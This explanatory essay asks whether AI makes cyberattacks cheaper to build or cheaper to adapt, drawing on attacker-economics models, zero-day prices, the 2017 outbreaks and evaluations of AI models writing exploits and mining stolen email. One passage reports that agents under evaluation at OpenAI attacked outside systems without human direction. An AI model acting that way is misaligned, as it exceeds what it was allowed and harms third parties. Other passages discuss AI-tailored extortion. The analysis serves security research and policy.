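# Does AI mainly make cyberattacks cheaper to adapt, or cheaper to build?

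## What is the difference between building an attack and adapting one?

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to gain access to a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. Building one means finding a weakness and working out how to use it, which is expensive but happens only once. The attacker then has to adapt the attack to each new target, which may run different software or employ different people. General-purpose AI models, which handle computer code as well as ordinary text, can help with both jobs. Which of the two they have made cheaper affects who can attack and how many targets are at risk. It also affects where AI companies and governments should set their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards for a model.

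### From a weakness to a profit

Suppose a company sells an appointment-booking program that thousands of clinics run on their own servers, and a mistake in its code would let an outsider read patients' records. The mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw. Most of the official definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) entry for *vulnerability* cover weak procedures and controls as well as bad code. A clinic that never changed its server's default password has a vulnerability too, even if the program is sound.

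To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit are separate jobs. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI can do in vulnerability research, calls the first job discovery, which means reporting a real weakness without being pointed to a candidate. Validation means taking a candidate, deciding whether it is real and, if it is, demonstrating it, for example with a working exploit. Someone who already knows where the flaw is can skip discovery.

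A flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to write a fix. The software company Red Hat notes that people also use the term for flaws that are already public but have no fix. The research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 and found an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

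Someone may eventually report the mistake to the company, which then writes a software change, called a patch, to remove it. The finder customarily waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. Lbath and colleagues examined a sample of 1,417 advisories from one large disclosure programme and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

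Publication turns the zero-day into a known flaw that every attacker can read about, and each clinic remains exposed until it installs the patch. Patches for some kinds of business software have taken more than six months to reach 90% of machines. According to a count by the telecoms company Verizon, cited in the same survey, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the known flaws under active attack in 2025.

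Exploits are only part of a cyberattack, and getting into a clinic's server does not by itself earn the attacker money. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides a profit-seeking attacker's work into choosing a target, gaining access, and turning that access into money. Security staff often use a finer division. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses a standard model with seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

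### Build cost, adaptation cost and running cost

Build cost is the one-off cost of finding a weakness and making a first working attack. In RAND's pre-AI data, the median time to develop a fully functioning exploit was 22 days after the flaw was found. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that finding the flaw could take months of expert research. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes build cost as a fixed cost that depends very little on how many people use the software. An exploit for the booking program takes about as much work whether ten clinics run it or ten thousand, which gives attackers a reason to concentrate on widely used systems.

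Adaptation cost is the cost of making an existing attack, or a published flaw, work against another system, organisation or person. Running cost is what each attack still costs when nothing about it needs to change, including servers, finding suitable targets and turning access into cash. It can be the largest of the three costs. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", a person who receives the money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this business far more than the supply of passwords, and a cheaper exploit would not increase the supply of mules.

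If *B* is the build cost, and *a* and *r* are the average adaptation and running costs per target, then attacking *N* targets costs roughly

*C*(*N*) = *B* + *N*(*a* + *r*).

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, so that *C*(2*N*) is much smaller than 2*C*(*N*). In a non-scalable attack, cost grows in proportion to *N*. An attack on a large population can be scalable only if *a* and *r* are both close to zero, because otherwise the formula's second term soon becomes much larger than the first. Mass spam is therefore scalable, while an attack that needs a day of research on every victim is not, even if its exploit cost very little. Herley made the same distinction earlier, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, between attacks whose costs hardly depend on the number of users and attacks that take effort for each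 one.

The formula also suggests why the same AI model could matter differently to different attackers. A spy agency with a single target pays all of *B* for that target, so it gets the full benefit of any cut in *B*. A gang with a million targets spreads *B* across all of them, so whether it makes a profit depends mainly on *a* and *r*.

### Three kinds of adaptation

A single average cost of adaptation per target hides some differences in where the work starts. An attacker can start from a published flaw, from an attack that already works on another system, or from one that already works on another victim.

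**From a published flaw to a working attack.** Once the booking company announces its patch, an attacker who had never heard of the flaw can try to write an exploit for it and use it on clinics that are slow to update. This is close to building, since the attacker may have to write the exploit from scratch, but it counts as adaptation here because someone else discovered the flaw. Lbath and colleagues report demonstrations in which AI models produced exploits within hours from public fixes. Whether such results show a collapse in the cost of building or of adapting depends on this classification.

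An exploit that works on one clinic's server may fail on another's because the version or the surrounding network differs. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) distinguishes "commodified" attacks, which the attacker obtains ready-made and launches, from "tailored" ones, which take engineering for a specific target. Tailoring may mean modifying an exploit to fit the target's environment. If nothing the attacker has matches a flaw in the target, it means building a new attack rather than adapting an old one. The paper's example is the attack on Ukraine's power grid. The first intrusion got the attackers only into office networks, and they spent many months exploring before they reached the systems that controlled the electricity.

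An attack may need adapting for each new person or organisation, even if the technology stays the same. A fraudulent message that draws on the recipient's job and colleagues is more likely to succeed than one addressed to "Dear customer", but somebody has to do the research. Even guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog takes effort that the attacker cannot reuse on anyone else. Tailoring an attack also takes work after a break-in. Zhuo and colleagues argue that criminals relied on generic schemes such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because working out what was most valuable in each victim's files cost too much.

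An attacker has to build an exploit once for each flaw, adapt it once for each type of system, and tailor the attack once for each victim. Reducing the work of tailoring therefore does the most to make large numbers of individual attacks practical, while reducing the work of turning a published flaw into an exploit mainly shortens the time defenders have to install a patch.

### The AI systems involved

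A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind popular chatbots, is an AI model trained for many tasks and not specially for attacks. An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. The difference affects what an attack costs, because a chatbot that explains an error message saves a human attacker some time, whereas an agent may replace that attacker's labour for a whole stage of the attack.

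Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so the developer can refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it beyond its maker's control. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two open-weight models matched closed models released four and five months earlier on a set of cyber tasks. Its 2025 tests had shown gaps of six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the larger jumps in ability that followed. One later comparison suggests a similar delay. The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after the AI company Anthropic gave selected partners access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own test on web browser flaws, cited by Lbath and colleagues, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared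 with 14% for Mythos Preview.

### Two meanings of "new"

An attack can be new to the world, meaning nobody has used it before, or new to one attacker, who could not carry it out until now. If a novice uses a model to get a ten-year-old attack working against a clinic, the attack is new only to the novice, but the clinic now faces one more person able to attack it.

Both meanings appear in the cyberattack chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The chapter finds that AI had so far mostly accelerated or scaled existing methods and had not created new kinds of attack. It also reports that some attackers who steal data and passwords would be unlikely to act without AI. These findings are compatible because AI can enable new attackers to use existing methods.

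Much of the wider disagreement has the same source. Zhuo and colleagues concede that agents may not routinely find zero-days, but still expect them to do great harm by carrying out whole attacks faster and at lower cost. The objection that models only recombine what is already known does not address this argument, though it would be a good reply to someone who feared that a model would break into systems no human attacker could enter.

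Tests differ in a similar way. In a capture-the-flag challenge, success means retrieving a hidden piece of text from a computer system. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks and defences. Both can show what a model does unaided. An uplift study measures how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with whatever else is available, by comparing people who have a model with people who have, for example, only the internet. The result depends on who takes part, since a novice may learn a great deal from a model that adds nothing to what an expert knows. Uplift can therefore be large even when no one produces a new attack.

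Whether something is new and whether it was built or adapted are separate matters, as a few cases show:

| Case | Work done | New to the world? | New to this attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team finds an unknown flaw and writes the first exploit for it | Building | Yes | Yes |
| A team independently finds a flaw that another group is keeping secret | Building | No | Yes |
| Someone writes the first exploit for a published flaw | Adapting | The exploit is, the flaw is not | Yes |
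| A novice gets an old exploit working on a new target | Adapting | No | Yes |
| A gang rewords its usual fraud for another thousand people | Adapting | No | No |

Public records of software flaws show how easily different meanings of "new" can be confused. Lbath and colleagues found that people with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits for finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Each flaw was new to the public, but the ability to find flaws already existed and had apparently reached new people. AI is a plausible cause, but few of the records name the tool the finder used.

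### Google DeepMind's three categories of risk

Rodriguez and colleagues sort the risks from AI in this field into capability uplift, throughput uplift and novel risks from autonomous systems.

Capability uplift means an improvement in skills that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks. The capability is new to the attacker, and it can come from cheaper adapting or cheaper building. A novice might gain it because adapting an old exploit has become cheaper, while a criminal group might find its first zero-day because building an attack has. Evidence that less skilled people are launching more ambitious attacks is therefore not enough to tell which cost has fallen.

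Throughput uplift means more attacks, and faster ones. It corresponds mainly to lower adaptation and running costs for people who could already attack, but it can also come from building, as when a team finds ten flaws in the time it used to need for one. When the DeepMind researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, it solved 11 of 50 challenges, and they judged that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale and did not enable "breakthrough capabilities". That judgment was based on a model that is now long out of date. Their broader argument covers both building and adaptation. They see the main danger as a steep fall in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled, such as discovering zero-days, which is building, and writing targeted fraudulent messages, which is adaptation.

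Novel risks from autonomous systems are threats that arise when software scouts targets, deceives people or runs attacks by itself. They fit the division between building and adapting least well, because an agent can do both in a single run with no human labour to price. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that nobody had reported a real attack carried out by AI from start to finish. That changed in July, when agents under evaluation at the AI company OpenAI attacked outside systems without human direction, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in them over days to weeks. Lbath and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was among the victims, and the independent evaluator METR both confirmed this.

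## Why did attackers mostly reuse old attacks before AI?

Before general-purpose AI, attackers used almost none of the flaws that had been published. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research that found web attackers using about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. This is hard to reconcile with the traditional assumption among security engineers that an attacker will sooner or later use any weakness that exists. Official standards make a similar assumption in advising organisations to fix every severe flaw.

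Allodi and colleagues model a "work-averse" attacker, who will not build a new exploit while the old one still brings in a satisfactory return. The model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of targets that may each be worth little. It does not cover specialised groups, many of them working for states, that pursue a few valuable targets.

### The work-averse attacker

Suppose a criminal already has an exploit for one version of the clinics' booking program. The number of machines on which it still works at time *t* is

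*N* · *θ* · e^(−*λt*).

*N* is the number of machines the criminal could target, and *θ* (theta) is the share of them that had the flaw at the start. *λ* (lambda) is the rate at which users install the patch or otherwise protect themselves, *t* is the time since the attacks began, and e is the constant 2.718. If there are 10,000 machines and 40% have the flaw, the criminal starts with 4,000 possible victims. If half of the remaining victims patch every six months, *λ* is about 1.4 per year, which leaves 1,000 machines after one year and 250 after two. The exploit steadily loses value, but it costs almost nothing to keep using because criminals can automate the small changes that hide an old attack from security software.

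A new exploit requires a large payment up front. Call this fixed cost *F*, and let *R* be the revenue from each machine. The new exploit also reaches some machines that the old one could not. If *θ′* is the share of machines open to at least one of the two exploits, the number of extra machines is (*θ′* − *θ*)*N*. Allodi and colleagues show that the attacker does best by waiting until time

*T\** = (1/*δ*) · ln[*F*/*R* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)) · (*θ′* − *θ*) · *N*],

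where ln is the natural logarithm and *δ* (delta) is the discount rate, which measures how much less the attacker values money that arrives later. The first term in the square brackets is the cost of the exploit relative to what a machine earns, so a more expensive exploit means a longer wait. The second is the gain from the extra machines, which shortens it. The fraction in front scales that gain down, because users will start patching the new flaw too. As *F*/*R* approaches zero, the reason to wait disappears and the work-averse attacker turns into the all-powerful one of the textbooks, so a great deal depends on how far AI reduces *F*.

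Mass attackers mostly use flaws that others have already published, so for them *F* is mainly an adaptation cost. They seldom write their own exploits, and most take them from a shared pool, often by buying or renting them. This is why the model treats all attackers of one type as if they made a single decision.

### Testing the model on Symantec's records

The researchers couldn't observe criminals deciding when to write an exploit, so they measured the time between attacks. Their records came from the security company Symantec, whose products had detected attacks on more than a million computers, with up to three years of history for each. A signature is the pattern these products use to recognise an attack. The paper's subtitle refers to two million attack signatures, but Symantec's data contained only 1,573 different ones. The larger number refers to 2.3 million observations, each pairing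 an attack with a later one on the same or a similar machine. The researchers matched the signatures to specific flaws and discarded 112 that could have referred to more than one flaw.

If attackers are work-averse, they should use only one exploit per version of a program, because a second would give them access to few additional machines. In all four categories of software, the later attack did most often use the same flaw as the earlier one. Work-averse attackers who do switch flaws should usually also switch to a different version of the program. That was true of browser plug-ins. For server software the difference was too small to be meaningful, and for office-type programs there were no switches of either kind to compare.

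Internet Explorer, the only browser in the data, seemed to break the rule, because attackers had switched between flaws in the same version more often than between versions. Removing a single pair of flaws, published 98 days apart, restored the expected order. The public exploit code for the two was nearly identical, so anyone who had one exploit could make the other with very little extra work. This is only one case, but it suggests that attackers would readily use a second flaw when adapting an existing exploit took very little work.

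Work-averse attackers should also prefer flaws of low complexity, for which an exploit works reliably without much engineering. Such an exploit takes less work, so it can be worthwhile even if it hits fewer machines. The model therefore implies that attackers who switch to a simple flaw will hit fewer machines with it. With all the controls included, the estimated reduction was 27% to 37%, depending on the statistical method. This fits the idea that attackers weigh the work an exploit takes against what they gain from it, but it is only indirect evidence that they prefer simple flaws, because it does not measure how often they chose a simple flaw over a complex one.

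The clearest result is how slowly attackers moved to new exploits. Using standard estimates of how people discount future income, Allodi and colleagues expected attackers to wait at least 100 days before a new exploit became worthwhile. In fact, a machine became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old one only after about 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the life of an exploit at two years. It also found that the timing of new exploits followed the software's update cycle and had little to do with when new flaws were published. Both papers used Symantec's records, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation.

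The evidence has weaknesses. Even the full regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. In the simplest version, the effect of time between attacks ran opposite to the prediction, and it reversed only when the researchers controlled for differences between users or in the complexity of the flaws. The records date from 2013 or earlier and include only attacks that Symantec's products could recognise, so they would not include a new exploit that escaped detection.

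The researchers also could not link attacks to individual attackers, which leaves room for other explanations. Perhaps only a handful of people had the skill to write exploits, and they had no time to write more. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because criminal markets contained many competing sellers. Attackers may also have had trouble finding suppliers for the different parts of an attack. Either problem would produce the same slow turnover of attacks, even if attackers were willing to do the work.

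One of those markets provides evidence that cost mattered. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) describes a Russian criminal forum that Allodi took about six months to enter because its administrators checked each applicant's history. Its members sold exploits for known flaws at prices from $150 to $8,000, and some rented out packages of exploits by the week or month, which spread the fixed cost over many customers. Criminals were less likely to use the more expensive exploits on a large scale. New exploits reached the market more slowly than researchers had often assumed. But between 2010 and 2017, before general-purpose AI models could help attackers, the delay between the publication of a flaw and the sale of an exploit for it was already shrinking, at least for selected flaws.

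### Why mass attacks beat tailored ones

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that even with a working method, an attacker could not profit from spending effort on most victims individually. His example is a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer broke even, the campaign cost $2,800. At the US minimum wage, that money would have paid for one hour of work on each of only 386 victims.

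To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker has to make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. Herley writes the revenue from an attack as *N* · *Y* · *V*, where *N* is the number of people attacked, *Y* is the yield, or the share of them who become victims, and *V* is the average value of a victim. With the subscripts *n* for the non-scalable, targeted attack and *s* for the scalable one, the targeted attacker breaks even with the spammer when

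(*Y*ₙ/*Y*ₛ) · (*V*ₙ/*V*ₛ) ≥ *N*ₛ/*N*ₙ.

Better persuasion alone could not make up for reaching far fewer people. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic fraudulent emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. That 4.5-fold improvement is of little use to an attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people. Targeted attackers also need victims who are worth far more than average. For example, if a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker whose victims are each worth 1,000 times as much must still succeed ten times as often per person targeted to earn the same amount.

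Such victims are rare, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Attackers must also be able to tell who is rich, or they have to put the same effort into everyone. Herley concludes that most people never experience most kinds of attack, however careless they are. Mass attackers did not have to be selective, because extra targets cost them almost nothing. As Herley told a 2010 workshop, "you attack everyone as often as possible" (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, 2010).

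Competition further reduced the profit from targeted attacks. When many criminals automate the theft of the same thing, such as email passwords, supply rises and the price falls. A mass attacker can respond by sending more messages, but an attacker who needs an hour of work per victim can't, and so earns less from each success.

The spammer could not have profitably personalised the messages by hand. Each email in the campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent. Even if personalisation had raised the yield 4.5 times, it would have been worth doing only at a cost of two or three thousandths of a cent per message, which is too little to pay for any human effort. The exact threshold is unreliable because the calculation combines a yield from one experiment with revenue from an unrelated campaign, but even a much larger gain from personalisation would not have covered the cost of human work.

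### What a zero-day cost

Exploits for unpublished flaws were far more expensive. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND study that reported the average life of 6.9 years, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that the labour to make one cost about $30,000. They assumed a salary of $150,000, plus 40% for the employer's other costs, and allowed 30 days to find the flaw and 22 days to write the exploit. The estimate is a minimum because it excludes equipment, testing and all the searches that found nothing. Developers finished 71% of the exploits within a month of finding the flaw, but the slowest took 955 days.

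Buyers usually paid much more than the cost of the labour:

| What the money bought | Typical price before AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-day exploit, sold to a government | $50,000–$100,000, sometimes up to $300,000 | Ablon and Bogart |
| An exploit for the Flash media player, sold to criminals | $30,000–$50,000 | Ablon and Bogart |
| An exploit for a known flaw, on a Russian criminal forum | $150–$8,000 | Allodi |
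| A report of a flaw, through a public reward programme | $300–$650 on average | Ablon and Bogart |

The prices are for different goods. A reward programme often needs only a description of the flaw, while a government wants a reliable exploit that nobody else is using, and a criminal seller can supply the same exploit to many customers. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price of a zero-day to its scarcity and its value to the buyer. A criminal who could make money from unpatched machines had little reason to pay that price.

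Exploits that a government bought could stay secret for a long time. A quarter of those in the RAND data became publicly known within about 18 months, but another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.7% of the stockpile. The average lifespan of 6.9 years is partly a projection, since many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended. The researchers estimated how long those would last by assuming that the risk of discovery stayed constant over time.

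All the exploits came from a single source, and the researchers warn against applying the results to other kinds of collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on the study, calls the data set small and possibly idiosyncratic. It also points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while many critics of secret stockpiles worry about a rival intelligence agency finding the same flaw and keeping it secret. The study could not detect such cases.

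### State groups and the outbreaks of 2017

A state group may need to get into one particular ministry or laboratory. If that target installs a patch, the group cannot switch to an easier victim, even when thousands of other machines remain exposed. Work aversion makes sense for an attacker who can attack whichever machines are still unpatched, which is why Allodi and colleagues restrict their model to mass attackers. State groups can study a target in detail, look for a zero-day that fits it and tailor the whole attack. According to Ablon and Bogart, the attackers who sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme relied on four zero-days in Microsoft products.

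Zero-day attacks were a small part of the total, though their secrecy makes them hard to count. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) searched the same collection of Symantec data for flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. It found 18, including 11 not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. A typical zero-day attack lasted 312 days.

Attackers can sometimes reuse an expensive exploit that another group paid to build. The US National Security Agency reportedly used one exploit for Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so others could use it without paying to develop their own. In May, the operators of WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware, used the exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.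 The UK's National Audit Office found that the outbreak disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England and caused an estimated 19,000 appointments to be cancelled.

NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware, but most victims couldn't recover their files even if they paid. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The leaked exploit didn't cause all of that damage, since NotPetya could also spread in other ways and reach patched machines.

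The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. States, too, will reuse an attack that someone else built. As far as anyone knows, the exploit used in both attacks had been used for years to spy on selected targets. It did its greatest known harm after it was no longer a zero-day, when a fix for most of the affected systems had been available for at least two months.

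Slow patching can keep an old attack going for years. Ablon and Bogart mention a self-spreading program that still infected nearly a million machines six years after its discovery. An attacker's income can also be a poor guide to the harm done. WannaCry's victims paid only about $140,000 in ransom, which was tiny compared with the disruption it caused. The work-averse model estimates when a new attack becomes profitable, but an attacker who wants to cause damage may not wait until then.

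## What should happen when adapting an attack becomes cheap?

If attackers reused old exploits because new ones cost too much, and sent everyone the same message because tailoring cost too much, a fall in either cost should change what they do. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted that large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind popular chatbots, would soon lower both. Their argument covers attackers who want money, and it starts from a simple equation:

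value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit.

"Profit per exploit" means the profit from using the exploit on one victim. An attacker can increase total profit by earning more from each victim, reaching more victims or spending less on the exploit. The cost at the end of the equation is the build cost. Adaptation cost has no separate term and reduces the profit from each victim.

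Carlini and colleagues took the equation from an older model that kept the two costs separate. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) subtracts from the attacker's income a fixed cost of developing the ransomware and a cost for each unit of effort spent attacking organisations. Each extra unit of effort brings in fewer new victims than the last. So for a given ransom and given defences, the most profitable amount of effort depends on the cost per unit, while the fixed cost affects only whether the attacker goes into business at all.

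### Breadth or depth

Carlini and colleagues describe much the same choice as Herley did, between depth (a lot of work on one valuable target) and breadth (an attack that can hit millions of people). Their new claim is that language models remove the need to choose, since a model can study each victim's files without anyone having to read them.

If attacks become easier to adapt, extortion could become more personal. Ransomware locks files because nearly everyone wants their files back, but some people have backups, and many would pay more to keep a secret than to recover a folder. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) illustrates how much victims differ. A woman who values her files at $500 and trusts the criminals to return them will pay up to $500, while one who values hers at $1,000 but has no confidence in getting them back may pay nothing. An attacker who demands the same sum from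 everyone will ask too little of some victims and too much of others. With a model that can work out what each victim cares about, the attacker could set each demand individually.

Carlini and colleagues also predicted that attacks would become cheaper to build, though in a modest way. An attack costs nearly the same to build however many people use the software, so attackers and most honest researchers had ignored obscure programs, leaving easy flaws in place. If a model could find those flaws for very little money, thousands of small programs might become worth attacking. They did not think that models of the time could match human experts at finding new flaws in popular software.

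The paper predicted that the models' mistakes would matter little. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. That is reasonable when a failed attempt has no further consequences, but some failures expose the whole attack. In the paper's own example, a criminal sends fraudulent messages from a victim's account, and one suspicious recipient can warn the victim.

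### What the attacks cost in 2025

The researchers searched half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron to see whether depth had become affordable. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data processed the whole archive for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords. Its precision was just below 70%, so about three in ten of the items it flagged were not passwords. For between $60 and $100, the most cost-efficient language models would give an attacker over 600 passwords at a precision above 95%.

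The model therefore cost at least 40 times as much to find about twice as many passwords. Carlini and colleagues calculated that it would still be the better buy if a password was worth more than $0.40, assuming that a human could remove the false alarms for free, which favors the older tool. On the other hand, the emails date from the early 2000s, when people emailed passwords more often, so a modern archive would probably yield fewer for the same money.

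A smaller test is more informative about adaptation. The researchers translated 1,000 documents, half of them containing passwords, into several other languages. The conventional tool did about as well in French and German as in English, but it found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total. The language model's results varied by no more than 6%. Somebody would have had to rework the older tool for each new language, whereas the model needed almost no adapting. Similarly, on test web servers that the researchers had set up, one model adapted the same password theft to five kinds of software written in four programming languages. It failed only to restart one of the servers.

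Finding material for blackmail was much more expensive. Only one of the models could reliably find compromising facts about someone's private life, and running it on the full archive would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. That is little to spend on blackmailing a rich executive, but far too much per person for an attack on a million strangers.

The researchers also tested their prediction about obscure software on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. For $270, a model reported 54 possible flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 19. Three of these were high-severity, or $90 each. Building an attack would have cost more, because the model could not produce working exploits and people had to check its reports by hand. The researchers judged the attack uneconomic because companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501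 for a flaw of this type. Since $90 is less than $501, that judgment also depends on the plausible assumption that a flaw affecting a few hundred people is worth a small fraction of one affecting millions.

In 2025 they concluded that all these attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. They did not expect that to last because, by an estimate they cited, the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years.

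### What has changed since

Three months later, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) described an academic prototype that could complete a tailored extortion run for about $0.70 in model fees. Criminal gangs had concentrated on prominent victims, with payouts averaging more than $2 million, and the paper argues that costs this low would make much smaller victims worthwhile. But the $0.70 doesn't include the work of collecting a ransom, which could easily cost more than the model. By November, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) no longer treated tailored blackmail as speculative, because criminals had already released malware that did it. Carlini thought that models discovering new zero-days was still in the near future.

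In simulation, AI models have already found profitable exploits for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. An exploit's value can therefore be measured in money. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The model found two new flaws and took $3,694 in simulation. The model fees were $3,476, leaving an average profit of $109 per exploit. Two exploits are a very small sample, and stealing from a smart contract avoids most of the trouble of turning access into cash. Even so, the experiment covered its costs, which the browser-extension test probably did not.

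Each attempt on a contract cost $1.22, but nearly all the attempts failed, so each success cost $1,738 on average. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of one success is *c*/*p*. The cost of building an attack can therefore fall because models become more capable or because each attempt costs less. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda argues that the 2025 equation left out the number of attempts an attacker can afford. But more attempts help only if *p* is above zero, which may not be true for the hardest tasks.

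The same project shows how much adaptation can add to an attacker's takings. On one flaw that real attackers had already used, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulation and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Both had a working exploit, but Opus 4.5 took about three times as much because it attacked many more contracts with the same weakness.

Models are now better at attacking popular software than their poor reputation suggests. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview could take full control of a central component of the Chrome browser using 21 of 41 flaws. No other model in the same set-up succeeded with any of them. The flaws were already public, so the tests measured the ability to write exploits, not to discover flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues,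 2026) puts the cost of a working attack on published Windows flaws at about $2,000.

### A worked example

The effects of the two costs are easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose an attacker is thinking of building an exploit that could work on ten groups of targets, each of which runs a different version of the software and needs its own adaptation. Three groups are large and would bring in 500 each, after running costs. The other seven are small and would bring in 30 each. If *vᵢ* is the value of group *i*, *a* the cost of adapting the attack to one group and *B* the build cost, then

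profit = Σ(*vᵢ* − *a*) − *B*,

where the sum covers only the groups that the attacker chooses to attack.

At first, building costs 1,000 and each adaptation costs 50. A large group yields 450 after adaptation, so the three together yield 1,350 and leave a profit of 350. The attacker leaves the small groups alone, because spending 50 to earn 30 makes no sense. Now suppose that AI reduces one of the two costs by 90%:

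| Invented case | Build cost | Adaptation cost per group | Groups attacked | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 50 | 3 | 350 |
| Cheaper building | 100 | 50 | 3 | 1,250 |
| Cheaper adaptation | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 660 |

The attacker gains much more from cheaper building, which adds 900 to the profit but leaves the same three groups facing the same attack. Cheaper adaptation adds only 310, with 135 saved on the large groups and 175 coming from the small ones, but it more than triples the number of groups attacked. A group is worth attacking whenever *vᵢ* is greater than *a*, however much the exploit cost to build.

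Lowering the build cost adds no victims here because the attack was already worth building. If the exploit had originally cost 1,400 to build, the attacker would not have built it, and a cut to 140 would have exposed the three large groups for the first time. Lower build costs create new victims by making new attacks worthwhile, while lower adaptation costs create them by spreading each attack to more targets.

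### How each cost affects the other

An attacker should pay no more for an exploit than it will earn after adaptation costs. In the example, that limit is 1,350 when adaptation costs 50 and 1,660 when it costs 5. An attack that costs 1,400 to build would lose 50 in the first case and make 260 in the second. Cheaper adaptation makes the attack worth building even though the cost of building it hasn't changed. An increase in new exploits from criminals therefore does not by itself prove that AI has made exploits cheaper to build.

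The prediction about obscure software may depend on both costs. Suppose only the seven small groups use a program. If each adaptation costs 50, the attacker would not use an exploit even if it were free. If each adaptation costs 5, the groups are worth 175 in total, so an exploit that costs 100 pays for itself but one that costs 1,000 does not.

Cheap adaptation can also discourage building if the attacker already has something to adapt. Suppose the attacker in the example owns an old exploit that can be adapted to the three large groups for 400 each. Reusing it would earn 300, slightly less than the 350 from building the new one. If AI cuts all adaptation costs by 90%, adapting the old exploit costs 40 per group and earns 1,380, more than twice the 660 that the new one would now earn, so a work-averse attacker would keep using the old exploit. In a related result, *A Graph-Based Stackelberg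 Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a mathematical model of attacks on mobile networks, finds that defences that make known routes less profitable drive out ordinary attackers but can increase what a highly capable one gains by finding a new route.

Whether cheap adaptation leads to more new exploits or fewer therefore depends partly on how many old ones still work. Attackers can keep adapting their old exploits where users patch slowly, but those exploits lose their value where users patch quickly, and the higher earnings from each new one then give attackers a reason to build more.

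### How to tell which cost has fallen

If AI mainly helps with adaptation, attackers should get more use out of each exploit. If it mainly helps with creation, they should have more exploits to use. That difference should show up in several kinds of record:

| What to look at | Mainly adaptation | Mainly creation |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per exploit | More | The same or fewer |
| Flaws used | Known flaws, attacked sooner and in more places | A growing share of zero-days |
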